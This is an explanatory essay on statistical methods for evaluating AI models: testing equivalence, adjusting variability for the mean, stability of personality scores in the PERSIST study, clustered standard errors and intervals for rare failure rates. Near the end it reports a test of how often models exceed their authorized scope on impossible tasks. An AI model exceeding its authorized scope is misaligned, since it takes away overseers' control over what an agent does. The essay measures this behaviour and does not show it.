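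Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. Knopov and Shvai had earlier compared two ways of training an image model, with two training runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the methods failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.33). In the researchers' simulations of runs with the same variance, two runs per method passed only about 3% of the time. They would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance of passing, even if the methods were exactly equal.

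Comparing spread takes far more runs than that. Scaling from the interval above gives about 290 runs per model for an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, if A and B have truly equal relative SDs. If B's relative SD is truly 9% larger, the same chance takes about 760 runs per model.

Mara and Cribbie developed an equivalence test for variances that uses each score's distance from the median, like the Brown–Forsythe test. It performed best of the equivalence tests in their simulations. It suits a comparison of raw spreads but doesn't adjust for the mean, so the bootstrap interval is simpler for the adjusted ratio. Claiming that two models are interchangeable also requires testing the means. *Equivalence testing for functional data* (2014) uses one TOST for the average and another for the spread to compare devices that measure lung function.

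### Brain volumes in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome

People with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome are missing a small piece of chromosome 22. More than a quarter develop psychosis, but symptoms differ greatly from person to person. Rogdaki, Gudbrandsen and colleagues (2020) combined 24 studies, covering 988 patients and 873 controls, to test whether patients' brains also differ from one another more than other people's do (*Magnitude and heterogeneity of brain structural abnormalities in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*). They compared the groups' spread using both lnVR, which doesn't adjust for the mean, and lnCVR, which divides each SD by its mean.

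The table gives their results as ordinary ratios, where a value above 1 means more variation among patients. The difference in means is in standard deviations.

| Brain region | Difference in means | SD ratio (95% interval) | CV ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | −0.90 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.31) | 1.30 (1.14 to 1.47) |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.02 | 1.56 (1.15 to 2.13) | 0.89 (0.71 to 1.11) |
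| Temporal lobe | −0.84 | 1.13 (0.86 to 1.46) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.61) |
| Cerebellum | −1.25 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.34) |

The hippocampus belongs in the first row of the four-result table. Using lnCVR made the difference in variability larger there, although Rogdaki and colleagues describe it as the more conservative measure. Patients have a smaller hippocampus on average than controls, so dividing by the mean raises their variability relative to the controls'. The adjustment is conservative only when the more variable group also has the higher mean.

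Without each study's means and SDs, I would not conclude that size explains the extra variation in patients' lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. Adjusting for the mean lowers the variability ratio from 1.56 to 0.89, but a fall that large would require the patients' ventricles to be about 75% larger on average, and the pooled difference in means is almost zero. The studies disagreed considerably about the ventricles, and the three analyses may have weighted the studies differently.

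Neither ratio for the temporal lobe differs significantly from 1, but this doesn't show that patients and controls vary equally. The interval for the CV ratio extends to 1.61, so the patients' temporal lobes could vary much more than the controls'. Rogdaki and colleagues nonetheless write that variability there is unaltered, and they take this as a sign that the syndrome affects the region consistently across patients.

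They also point out that studies often recruit unusually healthy people as controls, which makes the control group artificially uniform. Similarly, a model's scores would be artificially uniform if an evaluator tested it on a narrower set of prompts than the other model.

### Choices that can change the answer

A difference survives only a particular adjustment on a particular scale. Reversing the harm scale reversed the result for the CV, and the ratio of B's spread to A's takes a different value with every index:

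| Index | B divided by A |
|---|---|
| SD | 1.67 |
| Relative SD | 1.09 |
| Latent SD, assuming logit-normal scores | 0.84 |
| CV | 0.56 |

Someone could make either A or B look erratic by choosing the index, and the choice of test gives them more freedom. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, a guide to comparing variances in medical trials, lists the Glejser, Levene and Bartlett tests for a single trial, and Levene's test has three versions. The evaluator should therefore name one index and one test before collecting the scores, and report the others as checks. If another reasonable index reverses the direction of the difference, as the latent SD does here, the evaluator should say that the adjusted result depends on the index.

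Testing many outcomes causes the same problem. Rogdaki and colleagues compared variability in eight brain regions and corrected for the number of tests. Under a standard correction, the second-smallest of the eight p-values would have to be 0.0125 or less, given how large the third was. The hippocampus had a p-value of 0.036 for the raw ratio, which would fail if that figure is uncorrected. Its p-value for the CV ratio was below 0.001 and would pass.

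If the two models' means do not overlap, the adjusted difference depends mainly on the assumed curve. The evaluator should leave such a result out of the four-result table or label it as conditional on the curve.

### Whether to adjust at all

Mestdagh and colleagues treat the mean as the primary statistic, so they think variability matters only if it adds something beyond the mean. Pellett and Valbuena's bird study gives a practical reason to agree, because an unadjusted measure of spread can lead researchers to explain an effect that isn't there. A developer could make the same mistake by looking for a cause of B's inconsistency when lowering B's average harm would remove most of the inconsistency.

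But treating the mean as primary is a convention. Mestdagh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the mean and the spread limit each other. On a 0–10 scale, a model with an SD of 5 must have a mean of 5.

The main objection to adjusting for the mean is that one cause may change both the mean and the spread. Suppose B is a copy of A with weaker refusal training, so that it sometimes answers borderline requests that A always refuses. The weaker training raises both. If the developer wants to know how much the change in training affected consistency, the answer is the full 0.80 increase in SD. Adjusting for the mean would remove most of that effect, leaving only 0.17.

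The amount an adjustment removes also depends on its type. Mestdagh and colleagues want to remove only the effect of the scale's ends, and they criticise methods that estimate the relationship between mean and spread from the data, because these can also remove variation that comes from behaviour. A location-scale model with an estimated γ2 has this drawback. The relative SD removes less, but in this example it still removes spread that the weaker training caused.

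Even if the difference in SD is small after adjusting for the mean, the difference in risk may not be, because users encounter the model's actual answers, whatever the statistical explanation for them. If the scores follow beta distributions, A gives very harmful answers (scores of 8 or more) in about 0.015% of runs and B in about 1.3%. With the matched SD of 1.83, B's rate would be about 0.65%. The higher mean therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in SD but only about half of the gap in very harmful answers. These rates depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and the extra spread that accounts for the other half may be due to chance.

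The raw spread and the rate of very harmful answers should therefore guide deployment decisions, while the adjusted difference is more useful for choosing a fix.

### PERSIST and the stability of personality scores

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, describes PERSIST, a large test of how consistently language models answer personality questionnaires. The abstract gives the number of models as 25, all open, but the methods list 29, including two Claude models that appear only in the experiments on reasoning. The models rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Two standard questionnaires supplied 71 statements, covering traits such as agreeableness, neuroticism and narcissism.

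In the main experiment, each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The researchers calculated the SD of the 250 answers to each question. The temperature was 0, so these SDs mostly measure sensitivity to question order rather than random variation between identical runs.

Larger models had lower SDs (p < 0.001), but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had SDs above 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning generally increased the SD. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour.

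They did not adjust any of these comparisons for the mean. This matters most for the effect of size, because larger models gave more extreme average answers, with higher scores on desirable traits and lower ones on undesirable traits. On a 1–5 scale, the maximum SD is 1.94 at a mean of 3.5 but only 1.05 at a mean of 4.7. Suppose a small model has a mean of 3.5 and an SD of 0.6 on some question, and a large one has a mean of 4.7 and an SD of 0.4. The large model has the lower SD, but its relative SD (the SD divided by the maximum for that mean) is 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the small one.

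Tosato and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that ceiling effects may have reduced the variability of larger models. Adjusting for the mean could therefore weaken their finding that larger models are more stable, but it would not weaken their broader claim that size brings only limited gains, and might strengthen it. The adjustment could increase or reduce the effect of reasoning, depending on whether reasoning moved the average answers towards the middle of the scale.

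They also argue from the raw SDs that rare answers two or three SDs from the mean could appear as sudden and dangerous changes in behaviour. An SD of 0.3 is weak evidence for this. A model that answers 5 in 90% of runs and 4 in the rest has an SD of 0.3, and so does one that answers 5 in 99.4% of runs and 1 in the rest. Only the second reverses its answer. An evaluator has to count the extreme answers to distinguish the two.

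*PTCBENCH* (2026), by contrast, measured models' personality traits five times under neutral conditions, found very little variance and inferred that the models have a stable baseline. The two studies need not conflict, because PERSIST changed the order of the questions. Neuroticism scores in *PTCBENCH* were also low to moderate, which may explain some of their low variance.

### A handful of models

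With enough runs, an evaluator can establish that model B's scores vary more than model A's. A claim about a whole class of models, such as large ones, also requires testing enough models, because more runs of the same few don't show how much the others vary.

Tosato and colleagues report that keeping the conversation history made models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent (p < 0.001). They had four models of that size and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of each change. With four models as the observations, the two-sided p-value could not be below 0.125, even if all four changed in the same direction. The observations must have been something more numerous, probably individual questions. The result is then good evidence about those four models on those questions, but not about large models in general. The same caution applies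 to Larsen's four models.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) handles this better in an equivalence test with ten models. It averages the repeated results for each model, then calculates the standard error from how much the ten averages differ.

A signed-rank test needs at least six models to reach p < 0.05, and then only if all six change in the same direction. Even six may be too few if several belong to one family, since models with similar training data and methods are likely to change together.

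## Reporting spread beside the average

Suppose one model scores 2 on the 0–10 harm scale in every run, while another scores 0 in 80% of runs and 10 in the other 20%. Both average 2.0. The first never gives a seriously harmful answer, and the second gives the worst possible answer one time in five. A report with only the averages would make them look equally safe.

The average can mislead even a reader who cares only about total damage. Suppose one model scores 2 on every answer, and a second scores 10 on a fifth of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 2. But if damage grows with the square of the score, an answer that scores 10 does 25 times as much damage as one that scores 2, so the second model does five times as much total damage as the first.

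### When an SD is enough

The SDs of these two models are 0 and 4.0, so reporting the SD would reveal the difference between them. For some purposes, the mean and SD are all a reader needs. If scores are bell-shaped and far from both ends of the scale, about 95% of them lie within two SDs of the mean. If damage grows with the square of the score, the average damage depends only on the square of the mean plus the variance. Evaluators also need the SD to work out how many runs their next test should have.

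As the PERSIST example showed, an SD alone doesn't reveal how often a model gives extreme answers. Adding the mean isn't enough. A model that scores 0 in half of its runs and 4 in the other half has a mean of 2 and an SD of 2. A model that scores 1 eight times, 2 nine times and 10 once in every 18 runs has the same mean and SD.

The mean and SD do set an upper limit. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of scores at least d above the mean is at most

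variance / (variance + d²).

The invented model B has a mean of 3.0 and an SD of 2.0. A score of 8 is 5 above that mean, so at most 4/29, or 14%, of its scores can be 8 or higher. For model A, with a mean of 1.0 and an SD of 1.2, the limit is 3%. Both limits are far above the earlier beta-distribution estimates (1.3% for B and 0.015% for A), so they are too loose for most safety claims.

A safety report should therefore give the share of answers at or above a severity threshold. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing any scores and base it on the judge's instructions. For example, it could be the lowest score that means "a reader could follow this and hurt someone". A threshold of 8 treats an 8 and a 10 as equal and ignores a 7. If readers are likely to disagree about where the threshold belongs, the evaluator should therefore publish the full distribution, which takes only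 11 counts per model on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10.

Official guidance now makes a similar distinction. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that study AI testing. The worst score in a sample tends to get worse as the evaluator adds runs, so two models' worst scores are comparable only if both had the same number of runs.

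### What "±" can mean

Three different figures for model B could follow a "±" sign.

| Written as | Figure after the sign | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 ± 2.0 | Standard deviation | How far individual scores lie from the mean |
| 3.0 ± 0.14 | Standard error | How much the mean would vary if the evaluator repeated the 200 runs |
| 3.0 ± 0.28 | Half the width of the 95% interval | A range for the true mean, from 2.72 to 3.28 |

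Model B's scores have a mean of 3.0 and an SD of 2.0, which is 14 times the standard error of the mean (0.14). A reader who mistook 0.14 for the SD would think that B almost never scores above 4. The evaluator can prevent this mistake by writing "mean 3.0, SD 2.0, 95% interval for the mean 2.72 to 3.28".

Error bars on charts are also easy to misread. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) points out that a bar extending one standard error either side of the mean has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but people read it as nearly certain to. Assuming independent scores with equal standard errors, the p-value for the difference between two models is about 0.16 when their one-standard-error bars just touch, and about 0.006 when their 95% intervals just touch. Readers therefore can't reliably judge a difference by whether the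 bars overlap, so the report should give an interval for the difference itself.

Arawjo also suggests replacing the hard-edged bar with one that is solid over the 95% interval and fades out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. Earlier experiments found that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars. But these charts show only uncertainty about the average. To show the spread, an evaluator should plot the scores themselves.

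### Miller's standard errors

Much of the later work on error bars for language models builds on Miller, who treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. For n independent questions, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(variance of the question scores / n).

For pass/fail scores with one answer per question, the standard error of the average is about √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the share that passed and n is the number of questions. Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each average, along with the number of questions.

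**Related questions.** Some tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error:

SE clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ].

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For example, if 100 questions come in 50 pairs and both questions in a pair always get the same result, the standard error is about 41% larger, as it would be for a test with 50 questions.

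In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, a set of maths problems each translated into several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

**Repeated answers.** If the model answers each question K times, the evaluator averages the K scores for each question and calculates the standard error from those averages. The variance of the overall average is then

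(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n.

Repeating each question reduces only the second term, the variance in a model's scores on the same question. Miller's example is a pass/fail test whose questions have pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

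**Paired differences.** When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation),

where the correlation is between the two models' scores on the same questions. It is usually positive because models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing usually makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost.

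Miller applies these corrections to two fictional models, one of which scores 2.7 percentage points higher on MGSM. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent and ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.2 points for the difference, so the difference looks significant. But the questions are translations of only 250 originals. With clustering and pairing, the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.1, so the evaluator can't tell which model is better.

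Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of size d in 80% of tests, using a 5% significance level:

n = 2.80² × (variance of the true differences + within-prompt variance of A / K + within-prompt variance of B / K) / d².

With 198 questions and plausible variances, raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

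All of these formulas describe uncertainty in an average, so variation between runs counts as noise to reduce. An evaluator could follow every recommendation, collect ten answers per question and still not report how much those answers differed. The evaluator can calculate the within-prompt SD from the same answers and report it in one extra column.

### Which questions the interval covers

Model B's standard error of 0.14 describes the uncertainty in its average on one prompt, not on prompts in general.

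NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but a precise estimate of generalized accuracy also needs more questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators have to state which one their interval describes.

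NIST also shows why the two kinds of variance belong in a report. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their answers to any one table problem were more consistent, while performance differed more from one table problem to the next. (For pass/fail scores with the same average, the second follows from the first, as with models C and D.)

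### Many questions from a few sources

A test can have many questions that come from only a few independent sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and recorded how much one small model's score changed from draw to draw.

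| Templates | Problems per template | SD of the test score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals had almost the same width in every row, so a reader could not have told from the widths that half of those in the last row were wrong. Resampling whole templates, a bootstrap version of Miller's clustering, raised the share of intervals containing the true score from 51% to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the same method produced intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two code repositories. None did when all 40 came from one repository, because data from a single repository contain no information about how repositories differ.

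Qiu gets that information from earlier results. The evaluator estimates ρ, the correlation between scores on two problems from the same source, and makes the same correction as for overdispersed pass counts, multiplying the ordinary standard error by

√[1 + (problems per source − 1) × ρ].

With ten problems per template and a ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is 2.77. Widening the intervals this way brought the share that were correct to between 93% and 98% when the problems came from 50 or fewer templates. The right value of ρ depends heavily on the test. For SWE-bench repositories it was only about 0.04, so concentrating tasks in a few repositories reduced precision much less. In either case, the report should state the number of sources as well as the number of prompts.

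### Small tests and rates near zero

Evaluators use the central limit theorem to turn standard errors into 95% intervals, since the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many important tests are too small for this approximation. Expert-written questions are expensive, and specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds.

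In a simulation of 80,000 sets of pass/fail results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true pass rate, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and did worse on smaller tests. An ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over pass rates from 0 to 1, and the shortfall is much larger at the low failure rates that matter for safety. As calculated earlier, a model that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. With 100 runs, the usual "95%" interval contains a true failure rate of 1% only about 63% of the time.

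Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single pass rate. One is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent results and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, which leads to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and takes the middle 95% of that distribution. Standard software calculates both in a line or two.

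The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true pass rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage. But the Wilson interval also did well without that assumption, and in further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

Miller's formulas are for large tests, and one of the examples needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works with thousands of questions. They disagree with Miller more about small clustered tests, where clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in their simulations. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size.

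Earlier sections bootstrap the intervals for spread from 200 runs or about 50 prompts, which is usually enough for an SD. For the share above the threshold, an evaluator should use a Wilson or Bayesian interval, even when bootstrapping everything else.

If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in 100 independent runs is (1 − r)^100. This chance falls to 5% when r is 2.95%, so 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

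| Independent runs with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 3.7% for 100 runs, because it allows for a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the 100 runs are ten repeats of each of ten randomly chosen prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never fails. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the share of failing prompts could be as high as 26%.

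OpenAI reports a zero of this kind in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The test measures how often a model exceeds its authorized scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. Even 20 independent cases per model would be strong evidence that Astra does it less often. But zero in 20 cases would be consistent with a rate of up to 14%, while zero in 1,000 would limit the rate to 0.3%. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding how much unsupervised access to give an agent.

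### A report on models A and B

The tables below fill in a full report for the two invented models as far as their data allow.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Prompts and independent sources | 1 prompt, 1 source | 1 prompt, 1 source |
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Model version, dates, temperature | Missing | Missing |
| Mean (95% interval) | 1.0 (0.83 to 1.17) | 3.0 (2.72 to 3.28) |
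| Within-prompt SD (95% interval) | 1.2 (1.02 to 1.42) | 2.0 (1.83 to 2.19) |
| Between-prompt SD | No estimate from one prompt | No estimate from one prompt |
| Shares scoring 0 and 10 | Missing | Missing |
| Share scoring 8 or more | Missing; at most 5 of the 200 runs | Missing; at most 27 of the 200 runs |
| Judge variance | Missing; one judgement per answer | Missing; one judgement per answer |
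| Run-level scores | Missing | Missing |

| Comparison of B with A | Estimate (95% interval) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.0 (1.68 to 2.32) | Independent samples |
| Raw ratio of SDs | 1.67 (1.38 to 2.01) | No adjustment |
| Adjusted ratio | 1.09 (0.94 to 1.26) | Relative SD |
| Check on the adjustment | 0.84 | Latent SD, assuming logit-normal scores |

The intervals for the SDs and the first two ratios assume that the scores follow beta distributions. An evaluator who had the run-level scores would bootstrap these intervals instead. The last row is there because it reverses the direction of the adjusted difference.

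Most of the gaps come from having only means and SDs. A file of the 400 individual scores would give the shares of scores at the floor, at the ceiling and above the threshold. Suppose B scored 8 or more in 3 of its 200 runs and A never did. The Wilson intervals would be 0.5% to 4.3% for B and 0% to 1.9% for A, and an exact test of the difference would give p = 0.25. The evaluator could be sure that B is more harmful on average but not that it gives very harmful answers more often.

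Estimating the judge's variance and the between-prompt SD requires new data. Until the evaluator tests more prompts, any conclusion about A and B applies only to the one tested.

In a test with many prompts, the interval for the mean should be calculated from each prompt's average score, or from each source's average if several prompts share a source. The report should also include the number of prompts that received the same score in every run.

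### What developers and official guidance do now

Error bars are becoming more common in published results, but their labels are often unclear. According to Arawjo, developers' charts usually show standard errors, if they have error bars at all.

| Organisation | What Arawjo found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy ± standard error for a mathematics system |
| Anthropic | Bars from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they show standard errors or intervals |
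| Scale AI | A "±" figure that the full leaderboard calls only a range |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled in only two views of the data |
| METR | Labelled 95% intervals, in a very light colour |

These examples come from one researcher, so they don't show how common each practice is. None of the figures that Arawjo could identify describes the spread of individual scores. Anthropic's label suggests that its bootstrap keeps the problems fixed and resamples only the attempts. If so, the bars describe performance on those problems and leave out the uncertainty about how the model would do on similar ones. Arawjo also cites a review in which only 16% of 445 academic papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test.

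The most detailed of the recent official guidance is the document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK and US both belong to. It tells evaluators to:

- run several trials of each item and document the number
- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian kind)
- check a language-model judge against human judgements on a representative sample
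- record the model version, provider, settings and code version
- keep full logs of both the model's answers and the judge's assessments.

It calls summary statistics such as the mean "insufficient on their own" and recommends that evaluators measure the variation between trials. But the figures it names for reporting all describe uncertainty in an estimate, so an evaluator could follow the advice and still leave out the within-prompt SD.

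The guidance also leaves out the safety tests in which a rare bad answer matters most. It is mainly about measuring capabilities, and it excludes tests of refusals, a model's behavioral tendencies, and agents.

One of its recommendations makes small samples more likely. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and the network rightly says they should do so on different items from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. A test with 200 items would then report on only 40 to 60, well within the range where Bowyer and colleagues found the usual intervals unreliable. (The network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more.)

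In January 2026, the US agency NIST announced draft voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results, and NIST took comments until the end of March. Princeton researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), so the drafters have evidence about consistency as well as accuracy.

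### The case for a shorter report

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating old prompts and adding new ones. New prompts give a better estimate of the average on similar prompts. In Miller's example of a pass/fail test with evenly spread pass rates, 1,000 answers give the following standard errors.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
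| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 |

For a fixed total number of runs, one run per prompt gives the most precise average but can't show how consistent the model is. Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate the average within-prompt variance, because half the squared difference between a prompt's two scores is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's variance. The loss of precision is small, so two runs per prompt are a sensible minimum for most tests. Estimating the spread on individual prompts or finding rare failures takes more runs.

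When agent tests are expensive, the evaluator can repeat a random subset of tasks. Repeating 100 of 500 tasks once adds 20% to the cost. If scores are roughly normal and their spread is similar on every task, this estimates the within-prompt SD to within about 14%.

Long reports are also harder to read, and a dozen figures per model would bury the ones that matter to most readers. The full tables can go in an appendix. A minimum version fits on one line per model:

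> Model B was run 200 times on one prompt and scored on a 0–10 harm scale. Its mean score was 3.0 (95% interval 2.72 to 3.28), with a within-prompt standard deviation of 2.0. The number of runs scoring 8 or more was not recorded.

The last entry should normally be a count, such as "3 of 200 runs", so that readers can calculate the interval themselves. If a report meant to assess the risk of severe harm has room for only one figure, it should give the count above the threshold, not the mean. The line omits the adjusted comparison, but readers can calculate the relative SD from the mean, the SD and the ends of the scale.

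Everything else can go in a file with one row per judgement, identifying the model, prompt, source, run, time, judge and score. Evaluation software already logs most of this information. The file doesn't need to contain the text of the prompts or answers, so an evaluator can usually publish it even when that text would be dangerous to share. Other researchers can then recalculate the intervals, choose a different severity threshold or try another adjustment for the mean without running the models again.
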